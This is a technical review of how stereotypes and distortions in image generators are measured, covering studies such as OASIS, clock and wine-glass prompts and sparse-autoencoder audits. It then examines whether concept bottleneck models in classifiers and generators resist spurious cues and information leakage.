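Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, compared the open models Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. They generated 2,000 pictures per nationality from each model with prompts such as "A photo of an Iranian person". They used a language model to list possible stereotypes and CLIP to detect them in the images. The *stereotype score* is the number of percentage points by which an attribute's rate in the images exceeds its real-world rate, with a minimum of zero. The table gives some of the underlying rates, in percent.

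| Person and attribute | Real-world rate used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian: man | 50 | 98 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian: turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69 | 38.2 |
| Iranian: beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Indian: man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Mexican: man | 48 | 95.1 | 85 | 50.1 |
| Mexican: mustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
| Mexican: sombrero | 50 (assumed) | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

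Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that newer models have lower scores but still produce strong stereotypes. The average score across the 15 attributes they measured fell from about 30 points in Stable Diffusion 2 to 24 in each of the newer models. This decline was modest and varied by nationality. For Mexicans, the average fell from 33 to 9 in Stable Diffusion 3, but only to 32 in FLUX.1. For Indians, it stayed between 8 and 9. Scores were highest for Iranians, and the researchers suggest that countries with fewer internet users have higher scores, but they compared only three countries, which is too few to support that.

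Some of the baselines are also questionable. When Dehdashtian and colleagues could not find statistics for an attribute, they treated it as a personal choice and assumed a rate of 50%. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore scored zero for sombreros, which appeared on 17.6% of the Mexicans it generated, although the true rate is surely far lower. A realistic baseline would raise all three models' scores for sombreros. The score also ignores underrepresentation, so FLUX.1 scores zero even though it generates far too few Indian men.

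There is no agreed baseline to replace these, and the choice can change the result greatly. For example, if women appear in 10% of a model's pictures of engineers, that is 40 percentage points below an even split and 15 points below the pictures of engineers in LAION, but it matches the LAION pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. An even split is a poor standard for some attributes, since it would require half of all Iranians to be shown in turbans. Comparing a model's output with real-world rates, rather than training rates, tests whether the data and the model together match the world, so a model can fail that test even if it reproduces its training rates exactly.

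In the OASIS work, Dehdashtian and colleagues found that 93% of the doctors Stable Diffusion 2 drew were men, compared with 78% for Stable Diffusion 3. They suspect that developers balanced the data after critics drew attention to the problem. But when asked for an Iranian doctor, Stable Diffusion 3 drew only men. FLUX.1 drew mostly women for "an Indian person" but only men for "an Indian doctor". If Dehdashtian and colleagues are right, the developers reduced the association for the prompt that people had been testing but left it in place for others.

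The stereotypes appear early in generation. Dehdashtian and colleagues used FLUX.1's first denoising step to estimate the finished picture. For an Iranian person, the estimate showed a beard and a turban even when the final picture had neither. They interpret this as a predisposition towards stereotypes. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that reproduced its lopsided training data perfectly would also start from something close to an average of the training pictures that match the prompt.

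### Errors in the detector

All these figures depend on software that labels images and sometimes gets them wrong. Dehdashtian and colleagues checked their version of CLIP against human labels. It identified gender correctly in at least 99% of their generated doctors, but it was right about beards in only 83% of cases on CelebA. A 17% error rate is unlikely to explain a beard rate of 99.7%, but it is larger than the 13-point difference between Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX.1.

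A detector can also share the associations it is supposed to measure. CLIP relies on backgrounds to recognize some objects, so it might classify a mechanic's gender partly by the overalls and the garage, and count some female mechanics as men. Seshadri and colleagues used the same detector on real and generated images, so many such errors should cancel when they subtract one rate from the other. Dehdashtian and colleagues compared the detector's counts with real-world statistics, so these errors remain in their results.

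Images without a clear subject can also make these audits less reliable. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated two earlier audits of gender and occupation using Stable Diffusion 2.1. They found 28% women where one audit had reported 31%, and 20% where the other had reported 32%. They think the larger discrepancy arose because many of the images had no detectable person in them. To identify gender, they asked a network that answers questions about images, "What is this person's gender?", which could prompt an answer even when the image showed no one.

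### Thirty-two thousand concepts

An audit can only find associations that someone thought to look for. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts concepts automatically with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's internal activations using a few features at a time from a large set. The researchers trained it on activations from DINOv2, an image-recognition network that learned without captions, and treated the resulting 32,000 features as concepts.

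They then took 10,000 captioned images from LAION and gave the captions as prompts to four older open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Using real captions avoids the mismatch that misled earlier studies of amplification. For each concept, they computed

δ = p(generated) / [p(real) + p(generated)],

where p is a weight based on how strongly the concept is active across a set of images. A value of 0.5 means that the two sets match. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, at which point its weight in the generated images is more than nine times its weight in the real ones. Because the weight depends on the strength of the activations, this does not mean that nine times as many pictures contain the concept.

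All four models had concepts at both extremes, with more suppressed than exaggerated. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The models failed to produce solid white on documents even when the caption called for it, which is a case of overriding. They exaggerated palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. They exaggerated the shadows even though the link between an animal and its shadow is causal.

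The two versions of Stable Diffusion had very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated much less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46), even though all the models had trained on LAION, so the data alone cannot explain every distortion. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to be more distorted, although Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 images may not capture the rarest ones properly. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on human preferences stayed closer to the real images than the ordinary version did, so later training can reduce some distortions.

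A model can show each concept at the right rate and still combine concepts wrongly. A model trained on the thousand photographs could put every cow on pasture and every camel on sand, which would make the correlation between animal and ground perfect. All four concepts would still appear at exactly the right rate, with δ at 0.5 for each. Finding that error requires counts of which concepts occur together, like those for jogging and leggings.

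### Ten past ten

Most of these measurements concern details that the prompt leaves open. Clocks are a good test of whether an association overrides the prompt, because the user can ask for an exact time and anyone can check the result. Advertisers nearly always photograph watches at 10:10, and image generators have learned to reproduce that time. When Analytics India Magazine asked DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI model, for a clock showing 6:30, both pictures showed 10:10. FLUX.1 Pro did much the same. In a short, informal trial of Adobe's Firefly, Digital Camera World's *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* found that pictures of clocks showed other times more often than pictures of watches did, which fits the advertising explanation.

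Larger tests followed in 2026. For *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), researchers asked several models for clocks at a variety of times, and human annotators read the dials. The most common result was 10:10 for all four models listed here:

| Model | Pictures | Share showing 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 33.7% |
| FLUX.1 | 1,000 | 26.2% |
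| FLUX.2 | 1,000 | 48.0% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 100 | 47.0% |

The models produced 10:10 in a quarter to a half of the pictures. If the hands landed at random on five-minute marks, 10:10 would come up once in 144 pictures. Drawing a clock hand at a precise angle is difficult, but that difficulty alone would scatter the hands around the requested time.

Black Forest Labs' newer model did worse than its older one. Part of the increase might come from clearer drawing. Annotators could mark a clock as unreadable, so a model that draws neater dials would have fewer of its failures put in that category. Even so, these figures show no sign that the association fades as models improve. The figure for Nano Banana is less certain because it comes from only 100 pictures, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. By October 2026, Google had released Nano Banana 2.1 and Black Forest Labs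 had released FLUX 3, so the table covers recent models but not their latest ones.

*It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested filling in and overriding separately, using prompts for a picture of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no times, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, all three were right in 34% of images across 20 current models. Describing the hand positions in words did no better, at 30%. Also supplying a drawing of a dial as a reference raised the figure to 75%.

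Getting all three clocks right is a strict standard. If each clock succeeded independently, 34% for all three would correspond to about 70% for a single clock. The real single-clock figure is probably lower, because a model that gets one clock wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. The results also depend heavily on which models are included. On the 12 models that ran on both of the study's platforms, digits worked in 54% of images and the reference dial in 81%.

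The success of the reference dial suggests that many models can draw an unusual time even when a text prompt doesn't produce one. Park and colleagues found something similar in their small diffusion models, which could draw a blue triangle before an ordinary prompt produced one. Captions probably explain this too. A shop selling a watch describes the watch but not the time it shows, so the model gets few chances to learn which words go with which positions of the hands. However, working from a reference image is an easier task, since the model can copy much of the answer. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that OpenAI now lets people base an image on a sketch, so ordinary users can also give the model a reference.

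### The glass that is never full

Wine glasses pose a slightly different problem from clocks. Photographs of clocks showing 6:30 exist, even if captions rarely mention the time, but hardly anyone photographs a wine glass filled to the brim, so the training data contains almost no examples. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks*, a public comparison of image models, includes a prompt for a glass of white wine level with the rim. The stated reason is that nearly every training photograph shows a glass about a third full. Asking for a "completely full" glass used to produce one that was half full.

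OpenAI's recent models seem to have improved on this. *openais image 2 just killed the king*, a company blog post, describes an informal trial in which GPT Image 2 (released in April 2026) was prompted for a full wine glass in front of a clock showing 3:50. The picture had a glass filled to the top and a clock at roughly the right time. The post attributes this to the way the model plans an image and builds it piece by piece, but a single picture can't show why a model succeeded. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2.5.

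Improvement on a famous failure is hard to interpret. *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025), an article about an earlier ChatGPT image generator, suggests two ways a model could come to draw a full glass. The model might have worked out what "full" means for a wine glass without having seen a full one, which would be compositional generalization. Or somebody at OpenAI might have added pictures of overflowing glasses to the training data, which would fill one gap in the training support and leave the others, just as balancing the pictures of doctors may have left those of Iranian doctors unchanged. To tell these apart, a tester would need combinations that nobody has publicized, such as a full eggcup or gravy boat, and a way to check that they were absent from the training data.

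## Do concept bottlenecks keep image classifiers from using spurious cues?

Most of the evidence on whether concept bottlenecks reduce the use of spurious cues comes from image classifiers, because bottlenecks were used in classifiers before generators. Researchers who study classifiers can build their own training data, so they know exactly which combinations of features it contains. They plant a correlation in the training pictures, reverse it in the test pictures and count the errors. Scoring is also easier than for generators, because a photograph of a gull has one correct label, while a prompt for "a gull" leaves the background open.

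### From picture to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived a design that earlier systems for recognizing faces and animals had used. An ordinary classifier goes straight from a picture x to a label y. A concept bottleneck model splits the job between two networks. The concept detector g turns the picture into a short list of scores ĉ, one for each concept, such as "has red wings". The label predictor f then works out the label from those scores alone:

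x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires pictures that people have marked with concepts as well as labels. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, and 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, from which the model had to grade arthritis. They compared three ways of training:

- In *independent* training, g learns to reproduce the human concept marks and f learns to predict labels from those same marks. The two networks work together only at test time.
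- In *sequential* training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's scores, including its mistakes.
- In *joint* training, both networks learn together by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets g distort the concepts if that improves the labels.

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, joint training came within a few points of an ordinary classifier's accuracy, and the other two methods did somewhat worse.

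The design also lets a person correct the model while using it. If a radiologist disagrees with the model's score for a bone spur, she can overwrite it, and f will recompute the grade. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers call such a correction an intervention, but unlike do(·), it sets a value inside the model rather than in the world. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a score for swelling could improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis. The design limits the information available for predicting the label, but it does not require the concepts to cause the label.

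### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether that limit keeps out spurious cues. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training pictures, each species had its own randomly chosen type of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the background types among the species, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains. The table gives the error rates, in percent, on this test and on the ordinary bird photographs.

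| Model | Label error, ordinary photographs | Label error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 17.5 | 62.7 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

On the shuffled backgrounds, the bottleneck models' label error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard classifier's, although it was slightly higher on ordinary photographs. But they still mislabelled about half of the birds, at least twice as many as on ordinary photographs. They also got about eight attributes wrong per bird, up from about four. Pasting may have made some birds harder to recognize regardless of the background, so the new backgrounds may not explain the whole increase in errors.

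Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to shared concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, whereas each species appears against only one. This explanation is plausible, but sharing concepts protects less than it suggests, because the researchers assigned attributes by species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as black-winged. Since the background identified the species in the training pictures, and the species determined all 112 attributes, a detector could have learned every concept perfectly from the background alone.

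The detectors probably relied mostly on the birds because that was easier to learn. If 40 of the 200 species had black wings, a detector that used the background would have to learn 40 places instead of what a black wing looks like. If only one species had an attribute, the background would predict the attribute as well as it predicted the species label. Koh and colleagues call this a "toy experiment" and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

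### How a beak score can carry a background

Even a detector that gets every concept right can pass information about the background to the label predictor. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish ospreys from kestrels, and its only concept is "has a hooked beak". Both birds have one, so the presence of a hooked beak can't distinguish them. The training set has equal numbers of each bird, with nine in ten ospreys over water and nine in ten kestrels over fields. The detector gives a hooked beak a score of 0.99 over water and 0.95 over a field.

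Anyone checking the detector would count both scores as correct. But the label predictor receives the exact scores, and the rule "osprey if the score is above 0.97" is right for 90% of the training pictures. If the backgrounds are reversed in the test pictures, the rule's accuracy falls to 10%.

This is *leakage*: the concept variable holds information beyond the concept in its name. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. A learned variable Ĉ leaks information about the label Y if

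I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here the true concept gives no information about the species, since it is always present. The score gives 0.53 bits, out of the one bit needed to tell two equally common species apart. A variable can also leak information about another concept instead of the label.

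Joint training encourages this kind of leakage. Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.95 on half the pictures raises the average concept loss by only 0.02 (using natural logarithms), while information about the background lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.33. The leak therefore reduces the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 18. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for their joint model of birds.

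Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, because an accurate correction can make the label wrong. If a user looks at a kestrel over a field and confirms its hooked beak by setting the score to 1, the score rises above 0.97 and the label changes to "osprey".

### Evidence of leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage by reducing the X-ray model to one concept at a time. It compared each of these models with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so each model's concept score must have carried more information than the radiologists' mark. Some of that information could be a finer measurement of the same sign, since the marks come in coarse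 grades. But sequentially trained models could also have measured the signs more finely, and their errors of 0.56 to 0.76 were much closer to the oracle's.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), showed that leakage does not require joint training. They classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every picture, so a predictor based on their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the concept detector without any information about odd and even, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its scores. The predictor was right 69% of the time.

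This happens because a score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. Some of the other digits look more like a 4 than others do, so their scores differ even though all are low, and a label predictor can use those differences. If hooked beaks appeared over water more often than over fields in the detector's training data, the same process could produce the beak scores of 0.99 and 0.95 without the label influencing the detector's training.

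Mahinpei and colleagues also tried decorrelating the concept variables and giving the model a spare variable for a missing concept, but neither prevented leakage. Uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other, and the spare variable did not reliably learn the missing concept.

### Yes-or-no concepts

If small differences between scores carry the leak, an obvious remedy is to remove them. A *hard* bottleneck does this by passing on only yes or no for each concept, while a *soft* one passes on the scores. With a hard bottleneck, the osprey and the kestrel would both produce "yes", and the label predictor would have to guess. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this result on artificial data whose concepts were chosen to contain no information about the label. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard ones reduced it to about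 50%, as expected from guessing.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared the two designs on the bird photographs. It counted a picture's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

| Bottleneck | All concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
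| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, each concept predicted partly from earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The joint model with the smallest λ here named the species correctly in 82% of the pictures but almost never got all the concepts right. Correcting concepts by hand improved the hard models but made the soft joint and sequential ones worse, as it did for the kestrel. But the advantage of hard concepts in the table is partly an artefact, because Havasi and colleagues trained the hard models for 150 or 200 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60. The detectors in the plain hard model and the soft independent model had the same objective, so hardness alone cannot explain the difference between 68.0% and 48.1%.

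Hard concepts can also leak when there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, produced by dividing the space of images at random, captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Twenty yes-or-no concepts can sort images into about a million groups, and some of those groups will contain mostly birds over water. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) incorrectly states that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage from hard concepts than from soft ones. They claimed only that hard concepts can leak too.

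### Should some information bypass the concepts?

The other disadvantage of a hard bottleneck is that its list of concepts limits its accuracy. Ospreys and kestrels both have hooked beaks, for example, so a model given only that concept cannot tell them apart. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a *side channel*, a set of unnamed yes-or-no variables that the model learns. When they trained on only some of the bird concepts, the side channel made the hard model as accurate as the soft joint one, and correcting the named concepts still worked.

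For the ospreys and kestrels, though, the most useful unnamed variable would probably be "over water". A side channel keeps such information out of the beak score, which makes that score more trustworthy, but the label can still depend on the background. Havasi and colleagues can average out the side channel and predict from the named concepts alone, which would remove the background along with any useful features missing from the list.

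Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model designed to avoid leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model that added 500 unnamed variables to the 22 concepts was 73.3% accurate, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the first model's. Earlier models with that many unnamed variables had largely ignored corrections. He fixed this by adding a training term that measures the label loss after the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values, which teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections.

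These results make a good case for leakage when the goal is an accurate model that people can correct, but they don't address spurious cues. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but considers shortcut learning a general weakness of neural networks. The 500 unnamed variables might describe the bird's feet or the branch it is sitting on, and a test like TravelingBirds could help to tell which.

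### Right labels from the wrong concepts

With leakage, a variable can still represent its concept but also carry extra information. In a *reasoning shortcut*, the variables represent the wrong concepts, but the model still predicts the right labels. This can happen even when the rule connecting concepts to labels is correct.

Take the thousand photographs of cows and camels from earlier, and suppose the task is to say whether each animal is on its usual ground. The answer is yes for 900 pictures and no for 100. The model has two yes-or-no variables, "cow" and "pasture", and a fixed rule that answers yes when they agree. If training uses only the final answers, all four of these solutions are perfect:

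| "cow" responds to | "pasture" responds to |
|---|---|
| cows | pasture |
| pasture | cows |
| camels | sand |
| sand | camels |

More photographs of the same kinds would not help, because all four solutions give the right answer for every combination of animal and ground. If the model also has to learn the rule, even more solutions work. Two yes-or-no variables have four possible combinations of values, which can be matched to the four kinds of picture in 24 ways, and a flexible label predictor can adapt to any of them.

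Labeling the concepts in a few pictures can determine which solution is correct, but only if the pictures distinguish between the possible solutions. A labeled cow on pasture rules out the two solutions in which the variables respond to camels and sand. It doesn't show whether "cow" and "pasture" have been swapped, because both should be on. Detecting a swap requires a labeled picture of an animal on the wrong ground, such as a cow on sand. If one in ten pictures is of this kind, a random sample of ten has about a one in three chance of containing none (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The spurious correlation therefore makes the shortcut harder to detect, although it did not create it.

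Correcting concept values during training can also help tie a network's internal variables to concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the birds without penalizing it for wrong concepts. He picked one internal unit for each of the 22 concepts and, during training, overwrote it with the concept's true value before computing the label loss. Afterwards, the units predicted their concepts with an average score of about 81, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. As the label predictor learns to use the corrected values, it apparently pushes the detector to give the units the same meanings. The method still requires people to label the concepts to provide the true values.

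### Arranging the concepts in a causal graph

An ordinary bottleneck connects every concept directly to the label. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this misrepresents how the concepts are related. A model that predicts lung cancer from both "smoker" and "cough" could suggest that suppressing a cough would reduce the risk of cancer. Their alternative arranges the concepts and the label in a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. The model predicts each variable Vᵢ from its direct causes:

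Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ · Vⱼ, summed over the causes j of i.

The weights θᵢⱼ differ between pictures. An encoder extracts a list of numbers for each variable from the picture, and another network turns each list into that variable's weights. The encoder directly computes variables that have no causes in the graph.

Experts can supply the graph, but De Felice and colleagues also built a procedure to construct it automatically. A search algorithm looks for graphs that fit the recorded concepts and leaves a link undirected when the data cannot determine its direction. The researchers then query a language model with access to relevant documents ten times about each undirected link, and use its most frequent answer to give the link a direction or delete it. This addresses the problem with the table of cows and camels, where several causal histories fit the same counts, by drawing the missing information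 from what people have written about the world.

For images without concept labels, a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP labels the images with them. CLIP is sensitive to backgrounds, so its labels could introduce some spurious associations.

The researchers tested the method on data sampled from five published causal networks, on coloured digits, and on faces, birds and chest X-rays. Its accuracy was mostly close to that of an ordinary classifier. The automatic graph for Sachs, a network with 17 true links, had 17 errors with the search alone and 7 with the language model added. The graph for Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network with 66 links, had 22 errors with or without the language model. Several of these networks are standard teaching examples, so the language model may have been trained on text about them and could help less on a new problem.

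### Odd, even and green

In the most relevant of these tests, the model had to classify digits as odd or even, and colour was deliberately correlated with the answer. Every odd digit was green in training, but in the test every even digit was green instead. The search algorithm found the link between colour and parity, and the language model correctly deleted it.

All the models still failed, including the one with the correct graph. The encoder had learned to use colour, and a graph that connects the concepts cannot correct the scores it receives. The graph helped only after a person supplied the true digit. The causal model's accuracy then rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model tested. The ordinary bottlenecks improved less because their label predictors still used colour. This advantage is real but narrow, because a person who can supply the digit has little need for a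 model to classify it as odd or even.

In another test, De Felice and colleagues imagined a biased hiring manager choosing an actor. In their graph for the face photographs, attractiveness affected whether the manager judged someone qualified, and that judgement and having a pointy nose determined who should be hired. When they fixed the value of "qualified", the effect of attractiveness on hiring fell to zero in the causal model but rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in the ordinary bottleneck with a linear label predictor. The causal model's effect is zero by design, because its graph has no other path from attractiveness to hiring. The result therefore shows that the model follows its graph, and it would be the same if the graph were wrong.

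Information can also bypass the graph. When the researchers removed some concepts from Asia, a small medical network, an ordinary linear bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, but the causal model's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. They explain that the causal model's encoder supplies the missing information through the weights. This preserves accuracy as a side channel does, and carries the same risk. For example, deleting the arrow from colour to parity does not stop the weights for parity from depending on the colour in the picture.

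### Cues that pass through a concept

If a bottleneck has no side channel, changing the background cannot change the label as long as every concept value stays exactly the same. This prevents the classifier from using any cue that affects no concept value, such as a watermark that doesn't change any detector's output. The guarantee is more useful for hard concepts, which are recorded as yes or no, because a small change in a detector's score usually leaves the yes or no unchanged.

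The guarantee doesn't cover how the detectors arrive at their values. Margeloiu and colleagues examined the bird detectors with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency maps may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise reports that models could make predictions about a bird part without seeing it. In a more direct test that Sinha and Zhang describe, researchers covered the part of the picture that contained a concept, and the models still gave values for it.

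The way people label the birds encourages concept detectors to use cues other than the concept itself. If every crow is labeled black-winged, including crows whose wings are out of view, a detector has to infer the wing color from the rest of the picture. The crow's head is a reasonable clue, and in TravelingBirds the background was one too.

Correlations between concepts can also affect the predicted label. If "pasture" is on the concept list, the label predictor can use it to recognize cows whenever the animal is unclear. People can see that weight and set it to zero, which they can't do in an ordinary network. Correlations are harder to undo when the detector uses them to predict one concept from another. The most accurate hard model that Havasi and colleagues tested is designed to do this. This helps when two concepts exclude each other, like fur and scales, but it would also let "pasture"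 raise the score for "cow".

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such links by extracting concepts from small patches of an image. They point out that a model using whole pictures might connect "field" with "cow" because the two appear together, whereas a patch of grass usually contains no cow. However, they take their patch features from CLIP's image encoder, which mixes information from across the picture, so the score for a patch showing a cow may still depend partly on the grass around it.

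## What does a concept bottleneck change inside an image generator?

A concept layer in an image generator has to preserve enough information to draw the whole picture, including many details that aren't on the list of concepts, while one in a classifier only needs enough to choose a label. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second, unnamed part to the layer to carry everything else. This part maintains image quality, but it can also carry information about the named concepts, in which case switching one of them may have no effect on the image.

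These generators start from random noise, and the user steers the result by switching concepts such as "smiling" on or off instead of writing a text prompt.

### Where the layer sits

Ismail and colleagues added the layer to three kinds of generator:

- In a *variational autoencoder*, the concept layer is the first layer of the half that rebuilds the image from its compressed form.
- A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. Training rewards it when a second network mistakes its images for real ones. The concept layer's output is the generator's input, and an extra encoder converts labelled images into lists of numbers so that the layer can learn from them.
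- The diffusion model uses a *U-Net*, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a coarse summary and then expands it again. The concept layer comes just after the middle, where the summary is coarsest.

In each case, the layer receives the generator's internal activations h. For each named concept i, it computes two lists of numbers, wᵢ⁺ for "present" and wᵢ⁻ for "absent", and a probability ĉᵢ that the concept is present. It then passes on a mixture:

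wᵢ = ĉᵢ · wᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) · wᵢ⁻

In addition to the lists for the k named concepts, the layer has one list, wₖ₊₁, for everything without a name. To add a smile, the user sets ĉ for "smiling" to 1, so that the layer passes on only the "present" list for that concept.

The bottleneck restricts information less than its name suggests. The layer computes both lists from h, so the list for "smiling" can also carry information about the hair or the background. In the diffusion model, information can also bypass the layer through the U-Net's direct connections from early layers to late ones, and through the half-finished image, which goes back into the network at every step. A smile switched on late in the process may therefore conflict with a face that already has closed lips.

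### Keeping the two parts separate

Ismail and colleagues train the whole generator from scratch by minimizing three losses together:

L = L(task) + α · L(concept) + β · L(orthogonality)

The task loss is the generator's usual loss, and the concept loss compares each ĉᵢ with a human label. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute value of the cosine similarity between each named list and the unnamed one, which is zero when they are at right angles. Without this loss, the unnamed list could also encode the smile, and the later layers could use that copy instead of the switch.

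But lists at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose each list has two numbers, and training settles on these values:

| Face | Named part ("smiling") | Unnamed part |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Not smiling | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The cosine similarity is zero for both faces, so the orthogonality loss is zero too, yet the smile can be predicted perfectly from the unnamed part. If a user switches on the smile for an unsmiling face, the later layers receive (1, 0) together with (0, −1). That pair never occurred in training, so the loss doesn't determine which of the two controls the output. This is the same problem as the missing blue triangle, but inside the network. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their design is open to leakage, which also affects classifiers.

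The method needs images that people have labelled with concepts. CelebA has 40 labelled attributes per face, and the bird photographs have 312. But a GAN trained on CelebA was as easy to steer when about 20% of the faces were labelled as when all of them were.

### How often does the switch work?

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect each concept. They generated images until they had 1,000 without the concept, then switched the concept on and generated new images from the same noise. The *steerability* score is the share of new images in which the classifier detected the concept. The table gives this score in percent, with the score of the best conventional method for the same kind of generator in brackets. The conventional methods supply the concept labels as an input or use them for guidance.

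| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 21.3 (18.5) | 25.6 (9.2) | 23.1 (2.9) |
| Diffusion model | 14.8 (2.7) | 13.8 (7.2) | 12.6 (5.4) |
| Variational autoencoder | 10.7 (1.2) | 16.3 (5.9) | 15.5 (5.3) |

The concept layer outperformed the conventional methods in every comparison, with the largest advantage in the GAN with 40 concepts. But even in the best case, switching a concept still failed about three times in four. The conventional methods also did suspiciously badly. Classifier-free guidance turned a face into a man's in only 10.2% of cases, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion almost always depicts the gender that a caption states. Better-tuned conventional methods might have narrowed the gap considerably.

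Even the higher steerability scores look modest compared with replacing each face with a new one drawn at random. Men make up 42% of CelebA, so random replacement would produce a man about 42% of the time. The GAN with the concept layer did better, at 53.7%, but the diffusion model reached only 14.8% and the variational autoencoder 14.3%. Replacing the face would, however, change everything else about it, which the steerability score does not measure.

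When the researchers switched five attributes at once, one of the conventional GANs scored 55.0% and theirs scored 36.0%. They also set "male" and "smiling" in the variational autoencoder, inspected 50 of the resulting faces, and judged that 87% matched. The classifiers had found success rates of only 14.3% and 19.4% for those two concepts. Random faces will often already have the requested value, which could explain part of the gap, but even if half of them did, the classifiers' rates would imply that only about 58% matched.

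The layer did little harm to image quality. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On CelebA, adding the layer raised FID from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, a GAN for detailed images, and from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, but lowered it from 8.4 to 8.2 for the variational autoencoder.

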